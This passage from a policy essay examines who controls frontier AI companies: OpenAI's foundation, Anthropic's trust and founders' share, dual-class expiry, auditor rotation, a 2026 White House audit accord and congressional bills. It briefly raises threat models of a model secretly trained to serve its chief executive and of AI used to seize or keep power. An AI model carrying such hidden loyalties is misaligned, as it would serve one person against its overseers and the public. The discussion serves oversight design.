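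OpenAI has since reorganised. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. However, many of the foundation's directors are also on the company's board, so they would have to act against a board they sit on. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Inside the company, an advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or a designated alternative has the final say on whether the model is safe enough to release.

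### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic divides control between its seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

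The trust can therefore choose a board majority willing to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing explicitly excludes daily management and strategy from the trust's authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, an alliance between the chief executive and staff, like the one that defeated OpenAI's board, would have a formal role at Anthropic.

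The trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must first notify a committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Her seat lets a company executive learn about a choice before it takes effect, though it doesn't give her a veto over new trustees.

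The trust has no term limit, but only one of its five original trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Its weakness is that the trustees choose their own successors. If each of five trustees has an independent 10 per cent chance of serving the founders' interests instead of the public's, the chance that at least three do is less than 1 per cent. But if such a majority ever formed, it could keep choosing similar people, and carry-over could approach 1 even if every seat changed hands each year. To break up an existing majority of three, an outside body would have to choose at least three of the five trustees.

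The founders' special share also expires once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A founder who quits the company can lose a place in that group, so Anthropic's founders would find it harder than Page and Brin did to keep their votes after leaving.

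At least five founders must leave before the share lapses. If each independently leaves at a rate of *r* per year, the average wait is

(1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) / *r*

which is about 22 years if *r* is 0.05 and 11 years if *r* is 0.1. It could be much longer if departing founders can name replacements. A Reuters report on an earlier version of the filing, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), described the count as including founders "or their successors".

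Once the share lapses, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will not be able to replace all of them at one meeting. The trust's own share has no expiry date.

### An expiry date for founders' votes

The closest corporate equivalent of a term limit is a rule that turns shares with extra votes into ordinary shares after a fixed number of years. It is milder than a presidential term limit because the founder can stay on as chief executive, though other shareholders gain the power to remove him. Groupon, the discount-voucher company, listed its shares in 2011 and ended its founders' extra votes five years later.

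In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that permanent control becomes more harmful with time. A founder who was the best person to run a young company may not be the best person 20 years later. Founders also tend to sell shares gradually, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. Suppose a decision would cost a company $100 million but earn its founder $10 million. A founder who owns 30 per cent of the company would lose $30 million through his shares and has good reason to refuse, while one who owns 5 per cent would lose only $5 million and so gain $5 million overall.

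With ten votes per special share, a founder needs only about 9.1 per cent of all shares to control a company. Anthropic's founders could keep control with even less, because their special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote however few ordinary shares they own. From the figures Lichtenberg reports, they own roughly a tenth of the company between them. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of that, which would leave them about 2 per cent. Giving up the money weakens one motive to put profit ahead of safety, but it also means the founders would lose less if they ran the company badly.

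Research on share prices supports the idea that the drawbacks of dual-class shares grow as a company ages. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of shares. The dual-class companies were worth more on average when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years.

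In 2018 Robert Jackson, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published an analysis by his office of dual-class companies, in which some shares carry extra votes. It compared companies where the extra votes were permanent with companies where they were due to expire. The two groups had similar valuations at first, but seven or more years after listing, those with permanent extra votes were worth significantly less. The few companies that gave up their dual-class shares later also gained value.

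Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter that seems to favour founder control, but the figures cover only the first three years after listing, which is too short to reveal a problem that takes six or more to appear. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in those three years, while technology companies with one class of shares have trailed by 2.4 points.

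These companies were not assigned their share structures at random. Founders who agree to an expiry date may differ from those who refuse, perhaps by having weaker companies or being more willing to listen to investors. Share prices are also a poor measure of capture, because a company might become more valuable by gaining improper influence over a government.

Founders can also try to extend their control, much as some presidents amend constitutions to stay in office. In 2016 Zuckerberg used his votes to approve a new class of nonvoting Facebook shares, which would have let him give away most of his wealth and keep control. Investors sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, just before the trial. Bebchuk and Kastiel would allow extensions of founder control only if shareholders unconnected to the founder approve them.

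### Whether founders protect safety from investors

Anthropic defends its founders' control by arguing that investors might otherwise push the company to take dangerous risks. Its filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company has delayed some capabilities for safety reasons and chosen not to build image and video generators, which might have been profitable. Shareholders could punish such decisions because they see the lost revenue but not any accidents the decisions prevented. They might resemble the voters in Smart and Sturm's model, who vote out governors even for building useful flood barriers.

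This is a good argument against giving all the votes to investors, but a weaker one for leaving them with the founders. The founders could also become reckless, and the same special share would then protect them. An expiry date could instead transfer their votes to a body with a public mission. Anthropic's design partly does this, because the trust will have the largest say in electing the board once enough founders have left. But the change depends on founders leaving, which they largely control.

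Expiry dates may also come too late. If a company listed in November 2026 with a seven-year expiry date, which is within the range that the share-price research suggests, it could keep its special shares until November 2033. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If that plan succeeds within a few years, the founders will have made their most important decisions before the special shares expire. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading company could by then have power comparable to a state's.

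She suggests training models to obey the law rather than the company, and setting up internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing them. Outside auditors would have to check that the company had done both, and could do so without waiting for anyone to leave office. But the company could win over the auditors too.

### Two ways to rotate auditors

Companies have faced this problem with their financial auditors for more than a century, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose a paying client. Arthur Andersen had audited the American energy company Enron for 16 years when Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work.

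The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes the partner in charge of an audit hand it over to a colleague after five years. The European Union later went further and made listed companies, banks and insurers change audit firms.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must change | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the work | The whole audit firm |
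| Longest service | 5 years | 10 years; member states may allow 20 after a public tender or 24 with joint auditors |
| Break before returning | 5 years | 4 years |

The EU also requires audit partners to rotate, normally after seven years. America's audit regulator considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms in 2011 but dropped the idea after companies and members of Congress objected.

The American rule keeps knowledge inside the firm, but the new partner has the same employer, which still wants to keep the client. The earlier model of capture, with λ at 0.1, gives a rough comparison. If carry-over is 0.5, rotating partners every five years leaves audits captured about 44 per cent of the time. Changing firms every ten years, with no carry-over, leaves them captured 37 per cent of the time. The American rule does better if carry-over is low, but nobody has measured carry-over between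 partners.

### What auditor rotation has achieved

Rotating audit partners seems to have modest effects. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records of companies' accounts before and after the audit. Auditors made more corrections in the year before a partner had to leave and in the successor's first year. The departing partner may have taken more care because someone else would soon look at the work.

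Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential data from the US audit regulator. They found no evidence that audit quality fell over a partner's five-year term, and little evidence that a new partner improved it. Audit hours fell over the term while fees rose, as one would expect when partners learn about a client, so rotation probably loses some of that knowledge.

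Changing the whole audit firm costs more. Italy has required it since 1975, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that new auditors there worked about 17 per cent more hours in their first year but charged about 16 per cent less, then raised their fees. The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. In South Korea, which required firms to rotate from 2006 to 2010, Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found higher fees than before the rule and no clear change in quality.

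Auditors who are new to a company may also miss fraud. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent American accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years with a client than later, and no more common after long service. But most companies in the study chose when to change auditors, and a company with something to hide may dismiss an auditor who has become suspicious. The pattern might therefore be weaker under a compulsory rule, because honest companies would have to change auditors too.

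These results don't support the idea that long service ruins most audits. But like the studies of governors, they mainly measure average performance, not rare disasters. Even a ten-year limit can be too slow to prevent such disasters. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

### The auditors promised at the White House

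On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. Duball describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

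*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company chooses its own auditor and that the accord has no penalty for missing the deadline. Press accounts mention no minimum or maximum term for an auditor and no rule about rotation. A company could apparently keep a friendly auditor for decades or dismiss a critical one after a month. Early dismissal is probably the more urgent danger when an auditor may be about to report something serious.

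*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the auditors will report to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg explained means each company's board. No public authority will receive the reports, and the accord gives boards no new powers to act on them. At Meta, an auditor who found that Zuckerberg had secretly trained a model to serve him would report it to directors whom he can replace. At SpaceX, the directors couldn't dismiss Musk whatever the report said.

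The accord may still have some value. An auditor might find an honest mistake that the company wants to fix, and a written warning would make it harder for directors to claim they hadn't known about a danger. The accord may also lead to stricter rules. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch a standards body by early 2027. That body could limit auditors' terms, though the companies would be writing the rules for their own auditors.

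Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her question is a good one. Financial auditors have a regulator that inspects their work and can fine them. The accord creates no similar regulator for AI auditors.

### What Congress might require instead

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December.

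| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

The company doesn't pay a government evaluator and can't dismiss her, but she may still grow close to the people she works with every day, or hope to join them at several times her salary. The SAFE AI Act would create these risks most directly, because it would place evaluators inside the companies. America's nuclear regulator, which similarly stations inspectors at power plants, moves them to another site after at most seven years, so the plant gets a new inspector and the agency keeps the old one's experience.

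Government evaluators create a different danger if the president wants to use a company's systems to stay in power. A regulator who depends on the president might approve a model that obeys him and block a competitor's. Congress faced a similar problem with the FBI and gave its directors a single ten-year term, but presidents could still dismiss them. A long term would do little to protect the AI regulator unless the law also limited the reasons for dismissal.

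### Rotation with only a few qualified evaluators

Some companies struggle to find a new financial auditor without a conflict of interest, even though the field has four very large firms and many smaller ones. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and they draw on a small group of people. Paul Christiano, for example, led research at OpenAI, then founded the organisation where the evaluator METR began. He was among the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, later ran safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Nothing suggests he acted improperly in any of these posts. A rule against recent ties would exclude many of the people best able to do this work.

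Requiring companies to change evaluators could leave a company with nobody to hire. This could happen, for example, if each of the six companies had to replace its evaluator and any other evaluator had a 50 per cent chance of a disqualifying tie to that company.

| Qualified evaluators in the field | Chance that a given company finds nobody | Chance that at least one of the six finds nobody |
|---|---|---|
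| 4 | 12.5% | 55% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1% |

The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that ties are independent and that an evaluator can work for several companies at once. Still, the calculation suggests that a rule could work with ten evaluators but fail with four. Congress or a standards body could start by rotating the person who leads each evaluation, and require a change of organisation only when there are enough qualified organisations.

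The loss of knowledge may be smaller than in accounting, because AI companies replace their models so quickly. Much of what an evaluator learned about a model from 2024 is of little use in testing one from 2027. Her knowledge of the company, such as where it keeps its training records and which managers give evasive answers, stays useful for longer. The earlier formula for the best length of term gives five years if each change does as much harm as 15 months of capture (*K* = 1.25, with λ at 0.1).

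Like AI systems, evaluators could serve staggered terms, with two assigned to each company and one of them replaced every three years. This would require twice as many evaluators, unless each did a smaller part of the work.

Changing who chooses and pays evaluators may matter more than limiting their terms. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested a different system. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, a random draw assigned them to factories, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories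 polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random draw contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far simpler than looking for a hidden loyalty in an AI model. But the six companies could copy the whole arrangement without waiting for more evaluators to qualify. They could pay into a common fund, have an outside body randomly assign each company an evaluator with no conflict of interest, and have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tests.
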